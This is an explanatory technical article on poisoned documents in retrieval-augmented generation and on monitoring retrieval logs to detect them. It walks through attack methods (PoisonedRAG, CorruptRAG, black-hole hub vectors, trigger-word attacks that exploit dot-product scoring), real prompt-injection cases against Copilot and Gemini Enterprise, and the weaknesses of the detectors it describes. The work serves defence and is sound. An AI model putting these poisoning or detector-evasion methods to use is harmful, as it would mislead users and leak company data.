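# Monitoring retrieval for poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

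## How retrieval fills an agent's context and who can change it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search places relevant documents in a language model's input before the model writes its answer. Companies use it because a model's training data stops at some date and contains none of their internal files. With retrieval, an assistant can answer from last week's travel policy or a customer's open ticket, but its answers then depend on text that many people can write. A poisoned document is one that somebody added or edited so that the search will return it and the system's output will change. Monitoring retrieval means recording what the search returns for each query and looking for signs of such a document, which may turn up too often, crowd a single list of results, be suspiciously new, or come from a source that rarely appears.

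### From a document to the model's input

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides retrieval-augmented generation into a retrieval phase and a generation phase. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, the pieces that the system indexes and retrieves as units, because a whole manual is too long and varied to match one question well. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the index stores these embeddings. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with the stored embeddings.

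The comparison yields a relevance score for each chunk. Often this is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding *q* and the chunk's embedding *d*:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The query is "How do I get my money back for a cancelled trip?", its embedding is (3, 4), and the index holds five chunks.

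| Chunk | Embedding | Relevance score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel policy, cancelled trips | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Expenses FAQ, refunds | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2 |
| How to fill in the expense form | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 3 |
| Parking rules | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 4 |
| Canteen menu | (4, −3) | 0.00 | 5 |

(For the first row: 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63, the two lengths are 5 and 13, and 63/65 is 0.97.)

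The search passes on the top-k, the k highest-ranked results. With k = 3, those are the travel policy, the FAQ and the expense form. Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each chunk together and reorders the results. Suppose the reranker ranks the form above the FAQ and keeps only two chunks, the policy and the form. The software adds these to the user's question, and they become the retrieved context, the text from the search that the language model reads. The language model also draws on what it learned in training, so the retrieved context influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

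Now somebody edits the parking rules to cover cancelled trips as well, and the page's embedding moves to (7, 24). Its score rises to 117/125, or 0.94, which puts it third. Because the number of places is fixed, the expense form drops out of the top three, although nobody edited the form. The person who edited the parking rules needed no access to the model or the search software, a point that Arzanipour and colleagues make about poisoning in general.

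### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and chooses a tool, such as search, at each one. For example, an agent claiming back the cost of a cancelled trip may search for the policy, learn that large claims need a form, search for the form, and then search for the person who approves it. Each search adds another set of documents to the agent's context. If a poisoned document has a 2% chance of appearing in the results of any one search, it has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, chance of appearing at least once in five independent searches.

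When an agent searches several times during a task, it bases later queries on what it has already read, so a poisoned document retrieved early can steer the searches that follow.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe other differences between agents and chatbots. An agent acts with delegated authority, so a bad output can become an email, a transaction or a database update. It also keeps state from step to step, including partial plans, earlier tool results and stored memories. If it can write to a memory that it consults later, the effects of one bad retrieval may last beyond the task. For this reason, Microsoft describes the saved facts that persist across sessions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, as a new attack surface.

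### Ways in

The simplest way for an attacker to get text into an agent's context is to add a document to the index. Many companies index shared files, incoming email and support tickets, some of which outsiders can write. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term "external-content adversary" for someone who controls a web page, PDF, email, ticket or code repository that the system may later retrieve.

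Editing a trusted document takes more access than adding a new one, for instance a wiki login or a stolen password, but the attacker gains a page that people already rely on, with its address and history intact. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a scanner for poisoned indexes, assumes an attacker who can insert items or modify existing ones, knows the embedding model and can sample typical queries. Many real attackers will know less, but the assumption is sensible for testing a defence.

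An attacker can also benefit when the company connects a new source. When an administrator links the assistant to a supplier's wiki or a shared mailbox, everything in it becomes searchable at once, including anything strangers have put there. The attacker may have asked for the connection under a pretext, or may have been writing to that source all along.

Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* (August 2024) describes a test of such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which one employee shared a single Word file with a colleague in the same organisation. Sharing the file was enough to get it indexed, even if the colleague never accepted it. When he asked Copilot who the next chief executive of Microsoft would be, it gave him the false name from the file. Copilot also displayed the source, and a close look would have revealed the author. The post is good evidence that the attack was possible, but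 it shows only one success and gives no success rate over repeated trials.

The security company Noma found a weakness, which it named GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise and earlier in Vertex AI Search. The planted text contained hidden instructions, rather than a false fact as in Zenity's case, and caused company data to leak. It could be placed in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email, according to the Noma report quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. An ordinary search by the targeted employee then brought the text into the context, without the employee clicking on anything. Noma's researchers also stressed the role of configuration. Once somebody has set up the data sources, the system has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google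 Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes them, so one decision about a connection affects every later search. SC Media reports that Noma showed a proof of concept on video, told Google about the attack in June 2025 and worked with the company on a fix that was in place by November.

### In the corpus, retrieved, and acted on

Zenity Labs set two requirements for its file: the search had to return it, and its text then had to change the answer. Before either of these, the file had to be in the index at all. That makes three separate events, and discussions of poisoning often blur them:

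- the poisoned text is in the corpus, the body of documents that the system can search;
- the search retrieves it for some query;
- it changes the output.

Reported success rates depend on whether researchers count the times the search returns the poisoned chunk or the times the answer changes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that employees ask 40 questions in a day on the attacker's chosen topic. The search returns the poisoned chunk for 30 of them, and the answer changes for 12. The attack's success rate is 75% by the first measure and 30% by the second.

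Arzanipour and colleagues put the line at retrieval. In their definition, an attacker adds a set of poisoned documents $\mathcal{D}_{poi}$ to the knowledge base, which becomes $\mathcal{D}'$. The attack succeeds for a trigger query $q^*$ if the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns at least one of them:

$$\mathcal{R}(q^*;\mathcal{D}')\cap\mathcal{D}_{poi}\neq\emptyset$$

An attack can meet this definition without changing any answer, so the definition overstates harm. It still suits a retrieval monitor, because a log of search results shows which documents were retrieved. If a poisoned document matches no query for six months, it won't appear in the log during that time. The log also doesn't show whether the model treated a retrieved document as true.

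A reranker can drop a retrieved chunk before it enters the model's context. In the toy case, the edited parking page reached the top three, but a reranker that keeps two chunks could still have dropped it.

### Context share and retrieval rate

As a hypothetical example of the scale of these events, a company assistant has an index of 100,000 chunks, of which 2,000 (2%) are new or edited in any week. It handles 5,000 queries a day and returns 10 results for each, or 50,000 results a day. Each search counts as one query, so an agent task with five searches counts as five queries.

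The retrieval rate of a document is the fraction of queries for which it is in the top-k. Each query returns k of the N chunks in the index, so the average rate for a single chunk is k/N. In the invented assistant, that is 10/100,000, or 0.01%, and the average chunk appears once every two days. Habler and colleagues give 2–5% as the expected rate for normal documents and 20–50% or more for hubs, which are documents retrieved far more often than most. With ten results per query, an average of 2% would require an index of only 500 chunks, so their percentages cannot serve as thresholds for an index of a very different size.

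Context share is the fraction of one query's results that comes from one document, group of documents or source. It covers a single list of results, whereas the retrieval rate covers all the lists from a day or week. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the two invented documents below.

| | Memo on paying one vendor | Company glossary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 8 chunks | 1 chunk |
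| Queries that return it | 1 a day | 1,000 a day |
| Retrieval rate | 0.02% | 20% |
| Context share when it appears | 80% (8 of 10 places) | 10% (1 of 10 places) |
| Retrieved places per day | 8 of 50,000 | 1,000 of 50,000 |

Someone who watches only daily counts will miss the memo, because its chunks fill eight places a day, only twice as many as eight average chunks would. But the one employee who asked which account to pay got an answer built almost entirely on that memo, and if the memo is poisoned, the attacker needed only that one query. The glossary is retrieved at 2,000 times the average chunk's rate but never fills more than a tenth of any context, so someone who inspects lists of results one at a time will see nothing odd about it.

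### The retrieval log

Both measures come from the same raw material, a log with one record for each retrieved place. For the invented assistant that means 50,000 records a day. A record needs these fields:

| Field | Invented example | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | "Which account do we pay for Norvik?", 09:14, task 5512 | Groups results by search and by task |
| Document and version | Memo 318, chunk 4, version 7 | Identifies the exact text retrieved |
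| Source | Finance wiki | Gives each source's context share |
| Rank | 3 before reranking, 1 after | Separates the top-k from what the model read |
| Relevance score | 0.83 | Shows how close the competition was |
| Edit time | 3 March, 17:40 | Gives the age of the text |
| Indexing time | 4 March, 02:00 | Marks when the search could first return it |
| Index version | 41 | Separates changes in documents from changes in the search |

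An attacker can edit a page, wait for the agent to read it and then restore the old wording. If the log holds only the document's identifier, an investigator who looks up the page will find the harmless version. The index version is also useful to log because scores and ranks can change overnight throughout the index when the company switches to a new embedding model, and an investigator could otherwise mistake that change for an attack.

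Existing logging schemes cover only part of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft from an open-source project that sets standards for how software records its activity, has fields for the query text and the retrieved documents. Both are opt-in, and the query text field carries a warning that it may contain sensitive information. Each document should have at least an identifier and a score, but the draft defines no field for a document's version or edit time, or for the version of the index. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot give more detail about each resource the assistant accessed, including its address, its type, the action taken and a flag for a detected injection attack, but the documented properties include no rank, relevance score or edit time. An analyst could use those records to count how often Copilot read each file, but not to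 tell whether a file ranked only slightly above others or had been edited shortly before Copilot read it.

An operator can sometimes recover edit times afterwards if the document store keeps a version history. Ranks and scores are harder to recover. Unless the software logs them during the search, the operator has to rebuild the index as it was that day.

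## How poisoned documents come to dominate retrieval

A poisoned document can take up most of the search results for one question, as the memo on paying a vendor would in the invented assistant, or it can turn up for many unrelated questions, as the company glossary does. To take over one question, an attacker writes text whose embedding is closer to the question's than those of the honest documents. A document turns up for many unrelated questions because of where its embedding lies among all the others.

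### Taking over one question

Much of the later work on poisoning measures itself against an attack from 2024. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, considered an attacker who picks a question *Q* and a false answer *R*, and who can add a text *P* to the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ but can't see the rest of it. For the attack to work, they argued, *P* has to meet two conditions:

$$P\in\text{top-}k(Q;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\{P\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$$

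The retrieval condition, on the left, requires the search to return *P* among the k results for *Q*. The generation condition, on the right, requires the model to answer *R* when *P* is the only document it reads. This is stricter than necessary, since several documents could together produce an answer that none of them produces alone. But a document that produces *R* by itself has a better chance of producing it when the model also reads other documents.

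A poisoned text must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also support the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank near the top but contain no answer, while a well-written false passage might rank below an accurate page. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

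PoisonedRAG tested its attack on 100 factual questions from each of three standard datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, whose corpora hold 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The attacker added five texts per question, and the search returned five results. With PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. These figures are for the version of the attack in which the attacker has no access to the retriever.

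Since there were as many poisoned texts as places, the paper's retrieval score equals the context share of the poisoned texts. On Natural Questions it was 96%, or 4.8 of the five places. The same experiment also shows what happens when an injected text meets only one of the conditions:

| Injected text (five copies or variants, Natural Questions) | Context share | Attacker's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
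| The question itself | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters, tuned for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| A string tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| A false passage | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage with a part resembling the question | 96% | 97% |

The texts in the top two rows filled practically the whole context but almost never produced the attacker's answer, so a high context share in a retrieval log is, by itself, weak evidence that an attack worked. The false passage in the fourth row took nearly half the places even though no part of it was written for the search engine. On HotpotQA, such plain passages took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. An attacker may therefore need only a fluent false page on the right subject, and no knowledge of retrieval.

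A large corpus offers little protection. Five texts among 2.7 million are about 0.0002% of the corpus, but they compete only with the few texts that also match the question. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, and the success rate on the Natural Questions targets was still 95%.

The wording of the query matters more. When a language model rephrased each question before the search, the context share on Natural Questions fell from 96% to 83% and the success rate from 97% to 87%. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that wrote its own searches, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. Zou and colleagues don't explain this drop, but one likely reason is that the poisoned text resembles the full question, while an agent searches for something like a programme's title and season. To reach agents, an attacker would have to write text that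 matches the various searches a task might produce.

PaLM 2 is no longer available, so the success rates from 2024 are mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reran the attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The context share was again 96%, but the success rate was 62%. The paper traced part of the difference to the model that writes the false passages. When GPT-4.1 wrote them and GPT-4o-mini still answered, the success rate rose to 84%. The false passages were retrieved as readily as before, but how often they misled the answering model varied.

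### One document instead of five

Five near-identical texts on one narrow question are conspicuous, and an attacker may have access to only one page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, pointed out that PoisonedRAG's texts have to outnumber the correct ones among the results, which is easy with five texts. They checked 50 Natural Questions queries without any attack and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five.

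The CorruptRAG attack uses a single poisoned document. Because up to four legitimate passages may appear in the same context, the attacker writes the document to mention the correct answer and dismiss it as out of date. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct answer, but anyone who can use the assistant can usually get it by asking. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, joins set sentences together. The other, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite them as ordinary-looking prose, which is meant to affect related questions too.

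*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several attacks, each limited to one injected document per question. The tests used 100 targets from each of the same three datasets, five results per query and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, one document | CorruptRAG-AK, one document |
| --- | --- | --- |
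| Natural Questions | 34% (25.5–43.7) | 65% (55.3–73.6) |
| HotpotQA | 33% (24.6–42.7) | 49% (39.4–58.7) |
| MS MARCO | 14% (8.5–22.1) | 60% (50.2–69.1) |

PoisonedRAG is designed to use several texts, so this test puts it at a disadvantage. The answering model and the method of judging answers also differ from those of 2024, so the drop from 97% to 34% on Natural Questions can't be attributed to the number of texts alone. The comparison within each row is fairer. CorruptRAG-AK does better on all three datasets, with a wide gap on two of them and slightly overlapping intervals on HotpotQA. Zhao and colleagues were promoting their own attack, which also presents the false answer as an update, so they had no obvious reason to favour either of these two.

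Using a larger model didn't make the attacks much less successful. With Llama 3 70B, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 78% of the Natural Questions targets and PoisonedRAG on 30%. Across all four models and three datasets, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 41–78% of targets and PoisonedRAG on 10–47%. All four are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the largest current models would respond.

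For a monitor, the important change is in the share of the context that poisoned text takes up. A single poisoned chunk fills one of the five places in the list of results, the same as any other chunk. A rule that looks for lists crowded with poisoned chunks therefore can't find it, even though it dominates the answer.

### Competition for k places

To reach the top-k, a poisoned chunk has to score higher than the k-th best competing chunk, which is harder when the corpus holds more good documents on the subject.

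Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured this in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, which covers 13 attacks. They took five question-answering datasets and made two enlarged versions of each, adding 5 or 30 texts that supported the correct answer to each targeted question. The results for Natural Questions were:

| Correct texts added per question | PoisonedRAG: context share | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG-AK: context share | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
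| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

(Each attack evidently had five texts per question here. Some of the retrieval scores are a perfect 1.00, and with five results that is only possible with five poisoned texts.)

In a hypothetical example, a retriever returns the five highest-scoring chunks for a query. An attacker has added five texts that score 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.81. The best honest chunk scores 0.84 and the rest score below 0.75, so four of the five results are poisoned. Colleagues then write five more correct pages on the subject, which score 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.82, and the number of poisoned results falls to two.

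| Place | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Poisoned, 0.90 | Correct, 0.91 |
| 2 | Poisoned, 0.88 | Poisoned, 0.90 |
| 3 | Poisoned, 0.86 | Correct, 0.89 |
| 4 | Correct, 0.84 | Poisoned, 0.88 |
| 5 | Poisoned, 0.83 | Correct, 0.87 |

The poisoned texts have kept their scores, but their share of the context has fallen from 80% to 40%. The model now reads three texts that agree on the right answer instead of one. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also saw this second effect in the benchmark. When they raised the number of results on the enlarged datasets, the search returned more of the poisoned texts, but most attacks became no more successful because more correct texts came in too. The exception was CorruptRAG, which became more successful with more results on the dataset with five added texts.

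Returning more results is no defence by itself, though. On the original Natural Questions corpus, most attacks stayed highly effective with up to 30 results, because the extra results were mostly irrelevant text. Zou and colleagues had found that PoisonedRAG's success fell once there were more results than poisoned texts. The benchmark suggests that returning more results helps mainly when the corpus has correct texts to return.

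The experiment is good evidence that competition from correct texts weakens these attacks, but it probably overstates how much a few extra pages would protect a real company. A language model wrote the added texts for exactly the questions under attack, and the researchers put the question itself at the start of each text to raise its similarity. This gave the correct texts the same ranking advantage as the poisoned ones. Ordinary wiki pages lack that advantage because they don't open with the question a user will ask.

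Even with this help, the defence was incomplete. Adding correct texts weakens CorruptRAG-AK less than PoisonedRAG, because CorruptRAG-AK's poisoned text discredits the texts it competes with. On MS MARCO, with 30 correct texts added per question, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 44% of the targets, against 8% for PoisonedRAG.

Questions are therefore most at risk when a company has written very little about them. The hypothetical assistant might have dozens of pages that mention the rules for annual leave, but perhaps only one that gives a particular supplier's bank account. An attacker who targets the supplier's details has only one genuine page to outrank, and also stands to gain more than from an attack on the leave rules.

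### Why some documents turn up everywhere

The attacks described so far need a target question, but a hub, a document that is a near neighbour of a great many others, can be retrieved for questions its author never thought of. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that as the number of dimensions in the data grows, a few points become hubs, while many points are near neighbours of almost none. This effect, called hubness, makes retrieval rates very uneven, even in a varied collection. Hubs tend to lie close to the average of the data.

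The reason can be worked out for cosine similarity. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let *m* be the average of all the chunk embeddings and *u* the average of all the query embeddings. A randomly chosen chunk then has an average score of *u·m* over the queries. A chunk that points in exactly the direction of *m* has an average score of

$$\frac{u\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

The length of *m* is below 1 unless all the chunks are identical, so this chunk scores higher than the average chunk whenever *u·m* is positive. For example, if the average score is 0.25 and queries and chunks have the same distribution, then *u* equals *m*, the length of *m* is 0.5, and the central chunk averages 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, twice the average score.

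Whether a lead of 0.25 matters depends on how widely the competing chunks' scores vary. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. In two dimensions that is 0.71, so for any query some chunk will point in almost the same direction by luck, and a lead of 0.25 means little. Contriever, the search model in most of the experiments above, uses 768 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.036 and makes a lead of 0.25 about seven standard deviations. Unrelated chunks almost never overcome that lead by chance, so only chunks about the query's subject can beat the central one.

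Natural hubs are milder than this calculation would allow, because hardly any real text has an embedding near the centre. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the HotpotQA embeddings lie from their average and found almost none near it. Within each cluster of similar texts, almost none were near the cluster's own average either. This is plausibly because a real chunk is about a particular subject, which moves its embedding away from the average.

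### Deliberate hubs

Li and colleagues call this empty region a black hole. Their black-hole attack places vectors in it, and the attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will ask. When the planted vectors made up about 1% of the collection and all lay near the overall centre, they appeared in about 30% of top-10 results. When the researchers spread them over the centres of many clusters, the vectors appeared in about 80%. In its most successful setting, the attack reached 94.4% of queries.

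The gap between 30% and 80% follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two random chunks have an average similarity of 0.25, but two chunks about travel have an average similarity of 0.64 because they share a subject. The average of the travel chunks then has a length of √0.64 = 0.8. For a travel question, a vector at the overall centre scores around 0.5, and one at the centre of the travel chunks scores around 0.8. If the best real travel chunk scores 0.75, it ranks above the first vector but below the second. A vector at the overall centre therefore outranks unrelated chunks, but ranks below a good match when the corpus has one.

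In the invented assistant, one per cent of the index is 1,000 planted chunks, half as many as all the chunks that are new or edited in a normal week. If they took 80% of the 50,000 daily places in the results, each would appear about 40 times a day on average, a retrieval rate of 0.8%. That is 80 times the average for a chunk in this index, but far below the 20–50% that Habler and colleagues give as typical of hubs. An attacker with many planted chunks can therefore capture most of the results without any of them reaching that range.

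To find the centres, an attacker needs only a little data on how the embeddings are distributed. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who had copied 10% of the stored vectors got more than half the effect of one who had copied all of them. Another version of the attack replaces stolen vectors with public collections of questions and the same embedding model. It works because questions on different subjects have similar forms, and their embeddings tend to fall in similar regions. A small sample is also enough to estimate an average well. In the earlier example with an average similarity of 0.25, the mean of 100 random queries has an expected cosine of about 0.985 with the mean of all queries.

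The experiment plants vectors directly, but an attacker who edits a wiki page can only plant text, and has to find words that the company's embedding model will map to the right place. The attack is more direct when a company downloads a public dataset with precomputed embeddings, because an attacker can upload a dataset that pairs any text with any vector. Recomputing the embeddings from the text would remove the planted vectors. Li and colleagues also tried to defend against the attack by correcting for hubness and by filtering out suspicious vectors. The corrections either greatly reduced retrieval accuracy or gave limited protection, and the filter worked against some versions of the attack but not others.

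The most extreme published hub is an image that Tingwei Zhang and colleagues built using 100 queries in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). It ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, which shows how well a hub can generalise from a small sample. The rate may not carry over to a company's text index, because an attacker can adjust an image's pixels in tiny steps that nobody notices but cannot adjust words as finely. Text written purely for retrieval can look like gibberish, as the random characters in the PoisonedRAG experiment did.

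### Universal hubs and topic hubs

A universal hub appears in the results for queries of every kind. A topic hub appears for most queries on one subject, or most queries that contain a certain name, and rarely for anything else. The cluster centres in the black-hole attack produce topic hubs that cover the whole range of queries only as a group.

RAG Security Bench includes two attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, that target every query containing a chosen trigger word, such as a company's name. Their success depended heavily on the formula for the relevance score. On Natural Questions, switching from cosine similarity to the dot product raised BadRAG's success rate from 35% to 81% and Phantom's from 0% to 97%. The dot product equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both embeddings, so a chunk with a longer embedding scores higher for every query with which it has a positive cosine. Cosine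 similarity ignores length, so an attacker can't create a hub this way. PoisonedRAG, which relies on resembling the question, works about equally well with either formula.

In these tests, both attacks tried to make the system refuse to answer, which fits the generation condition. A document that appears for thousands of different questions can't contain a convincing false answer to each of them, but "I don't know" or a link to a phishing page could be a reply to any question. A topic hub can also use a specific false claim, since one false statement about, say, the approval limit for travel can affect many related questions.

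A topic hub is also harder to see in system-wide totals. Suppose 200 of the invented assistant's 5,000 daily queries concern travel, and a poisoned page appears for 180 of them. Its retrieval rate is 90% for travel queries but 3.6% for all queries, which is less than a fifth of the harmless glossary's rate.

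## Counting how often each document is retrieved

In the invented assistant, both the poisoned travel page and the harmless glossary would stand out in a count of how often each document reaches the top-k. Information retrieval researchers call this count a document's retrievability. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) describes its use in measuring how unevenly a search engine retrieves the documents in a collection. Researchers often summarise this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 1 when every query retrieves the same single document and no others. One extra hub among 100,000 chunks would barely change the coefficient, so a monitor for poisoning needs a score for each document.

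Two recent systems compute such a score. Adversarial Hubness Detector, the scanner from Habler and colleagues, examines an index already in use. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) describes a gate that scores each document before the search can return it.

### From hits to a score

Cisco's scanner first collects queries, either from a log of real questions or by using stored documents and the centres of document clusters as stand-ins. In their tests, Habler and colleagues sampled 10,000 queries per scan, half of them random documents and half cluster centres, and retrieved the 20 nearest items for each.

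Each appearance of a document in a list of results counts as a hit, and a hit has more weight if the document ranks near the top or is very close to the query. For example, if the weight is 1/rank, a document that ranks first for 10 queries scores 10 points, while one that ranks tenth for 50 queries scores 5.

The scanner then compares each document's hit rate with that of a typical document. The textbook method is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but a large hub raises both. Suppose seven chunks have 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 80 hits. The mean is 15.3 and the standard deviation 26.4, so the chunk with 80 hits is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The scanner therefore uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. In its usual form, the resulting robust z-score for a document with hit rate $h_i$ is

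$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\text{median}(h)}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}(h)},\qquad \text{MAD}(h)=\text{median}\,\lvert h_i-\text{median}(h)\rvert$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with standard deviations when the data are normally distributed. The seven chunks have a median of 5 hits and a MAD of 1, so the chunk with 80 hits scores 75/1.48, or about 51. Habler and colleagues treat chunks that score above 5 as potential threats.

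### Most documents have no hits

In a real index, most chunks have no hits. If the invented assistant runs 1,000 sampled queries with ten results each, the 10,000 hits can reach at most 10,000 of the 100,000 chunks, so at least 90% get none. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula divides by zero.

One solution is to set a floor under the divisor. Pathak and Sharma do this in one version of their gate, where the divisor can't fall below the rate that corresponds to a single hit. With a median of zero and a floor of one hit, the z-score is simply the number of hits. For the invented assistant and 1,000 sampled queries, the expected scores are:

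| Chunk | Retrieval rate | Expected hits, and so z-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average chunk | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Chunk of the memo on paying one vendor | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| One of 1,000 planted chunks that share 80% of all places | 0.8% | 8 |
| Poisoned travel page | 3.6% | 36 |
| Company glossary | 20% | 200 |

The planted chunks score above 5, but the highest score goes to the harmless glossary, and the memo looks like any other chunk.

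Small counts also vary by chance. If the 10,000 hits fell on chunks purely at random, about 15 chunks would still get three or more. Counting over a longer period helps because the average rises from 0.5 hits per chunk after a full day of 5,000 queries to 3.5 after a week. But an attack may then run for most of a week before the count is reliable.

Li and colleagues avoided the zero median differently when they tested a counting filter against their black-hole attack. They used a small sample of stored vectors as test queries, took the median hit count of only the vectors with at least one hit, and removed every vector with more than twice that many hits. When the attacker placed vectors at the centres of document clusters, the filter cut the context share of the attacker's vectors on HotpotQA from 77% to 7%. When the attacker instead used the centres of clusters of public questions, the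 share fell only from 93% to 92%. It fell from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions and from 39% to 17% on MS MARCO.

The filter failed because its test queries were documents. Questions tend to lie in a different region of the embedding space, so poison placed near questions is rarely among a document's neighbours. The same weakness could affect any count that uses stored points as queries, such as the k-occurrence, which *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) uses to measure hubness. Such counts don't always fail, since Cisco's scans also used documents and cluster centres and still found hubs that the researchers had fitted to queries. A company that logs its users' real questions already has a better sample and should use it.

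### Breadth and stability

A high count can come from one busy subject or from many unrelated ones. To tell these apart, Cisco's scanner sorts the queries into *C* clusters and calculates the share $p_c$ of a document's hits that comes from each cluster. It then computes a normalised entropy:

$$s=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c$$

The result is 0 if all the hits come from one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across all clusters. Suppose the invented assistant's queries fall into four clusters: travel, pay, leave and computers. If the glossary gets a quarter of its hits from each, it scores 1. If the poisoned travel page gets 97% of its hits from travel and 1% from each of the others, it scores 0.12.

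In the tests, universal hubs, which Habler and colleagues had built to match queries of every kind, scored 0.92 on average, and topic hubs, which were aimed at one subject, scored 0.06. The measure therefore helps detect universal hubs but makes topic hubs harder to detect. It also makes a document like the glossary look more suspicious, even though every department has good reason to retrieve it.

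The third signal is stability. The scanner adds random noise to the query embeddings, repeats the search and divides the new number of hits by the old one. A document near the centre of the embedding space should keep most of its hits, while an ordinary one should lose some as the queries drift to other subjects. By default, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each dimension, but the reported test used 0.15. The difference is larger than it looks. If a query embedding has length 1 and *n* dimensions, its expected cosine with the noisy version is about

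$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\sigma^2}}$$

The image embeddings in these tests have 512 dimensions, which gives a cosine of 0.98 for the default noise and 0.28 for the noise in the reported test. A query with a cosine of only 0.28 to the original is practically a different query. Under that noise, hubs fitted to many queries changed their number of hits by less than 4%, while hubs built as simple averages of documents changed theirs by up to 68%. Habler and colleagues present this as a way to catch the averaged hubs. But in their scoring rule, high stability adds to suspicion, so a hub that loses 68% of its hits gets a stability score of only 0.32 and looks less suspicious.

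Finally, the scanner adds up the signals, with a weight of 1.0 for the robust z-score, 0.5 for dominance within one subject, 0.3 for entropy and 0.2 for stability. Documents that turn up for the wrong medium, such as a text that appears in searches for images, get another 0.5. The scanner labels the top 1% of documents by total score "high" and the next 1% "medium". Because these cut-offs are percentiles, a scan of 100,000 chunks labels about 1,000 of them "high" even if nobody has attacked the index.

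### What the scanner found

Habler and colleagues planted 10 hubs in each of two image collections and 5 in FiQA, a collection of financial texts. Each collection had about 5,000 items. They set an alert budget, the fraction of items that people are prepared to review, and measured recall, the fraction of planted hubs that appeared among those items. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the scanner found nine of the ten hubs in each image collection. With 0.4%, it found all ten, along with ten false alarms. In FiQA, it found all five hubs with a budget of five items.

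The paper also reports 100% recall on the image collections at a budget of 0.1%. That can't be right, because 0.1% of 5,000 items is only five, and there are ten hubs. Another test in the same paper gives 50% at this budget, the highest possible figure. At a budget of 0.2%, the z-score alone found eight of the ten hubs, and the z-score plus entropy found all ten. Since the full scanner found nine, these differences of one or two hubs are weak evidence of what each signal adds.

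These tests involved a few planted items. Habler and colleagues also raised the poisoned fraction of the collection to 30% and measured the AUC of the z-score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hub scores higher than a randomly chosen clean item, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collection | Up to 2% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
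| Food-101 (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
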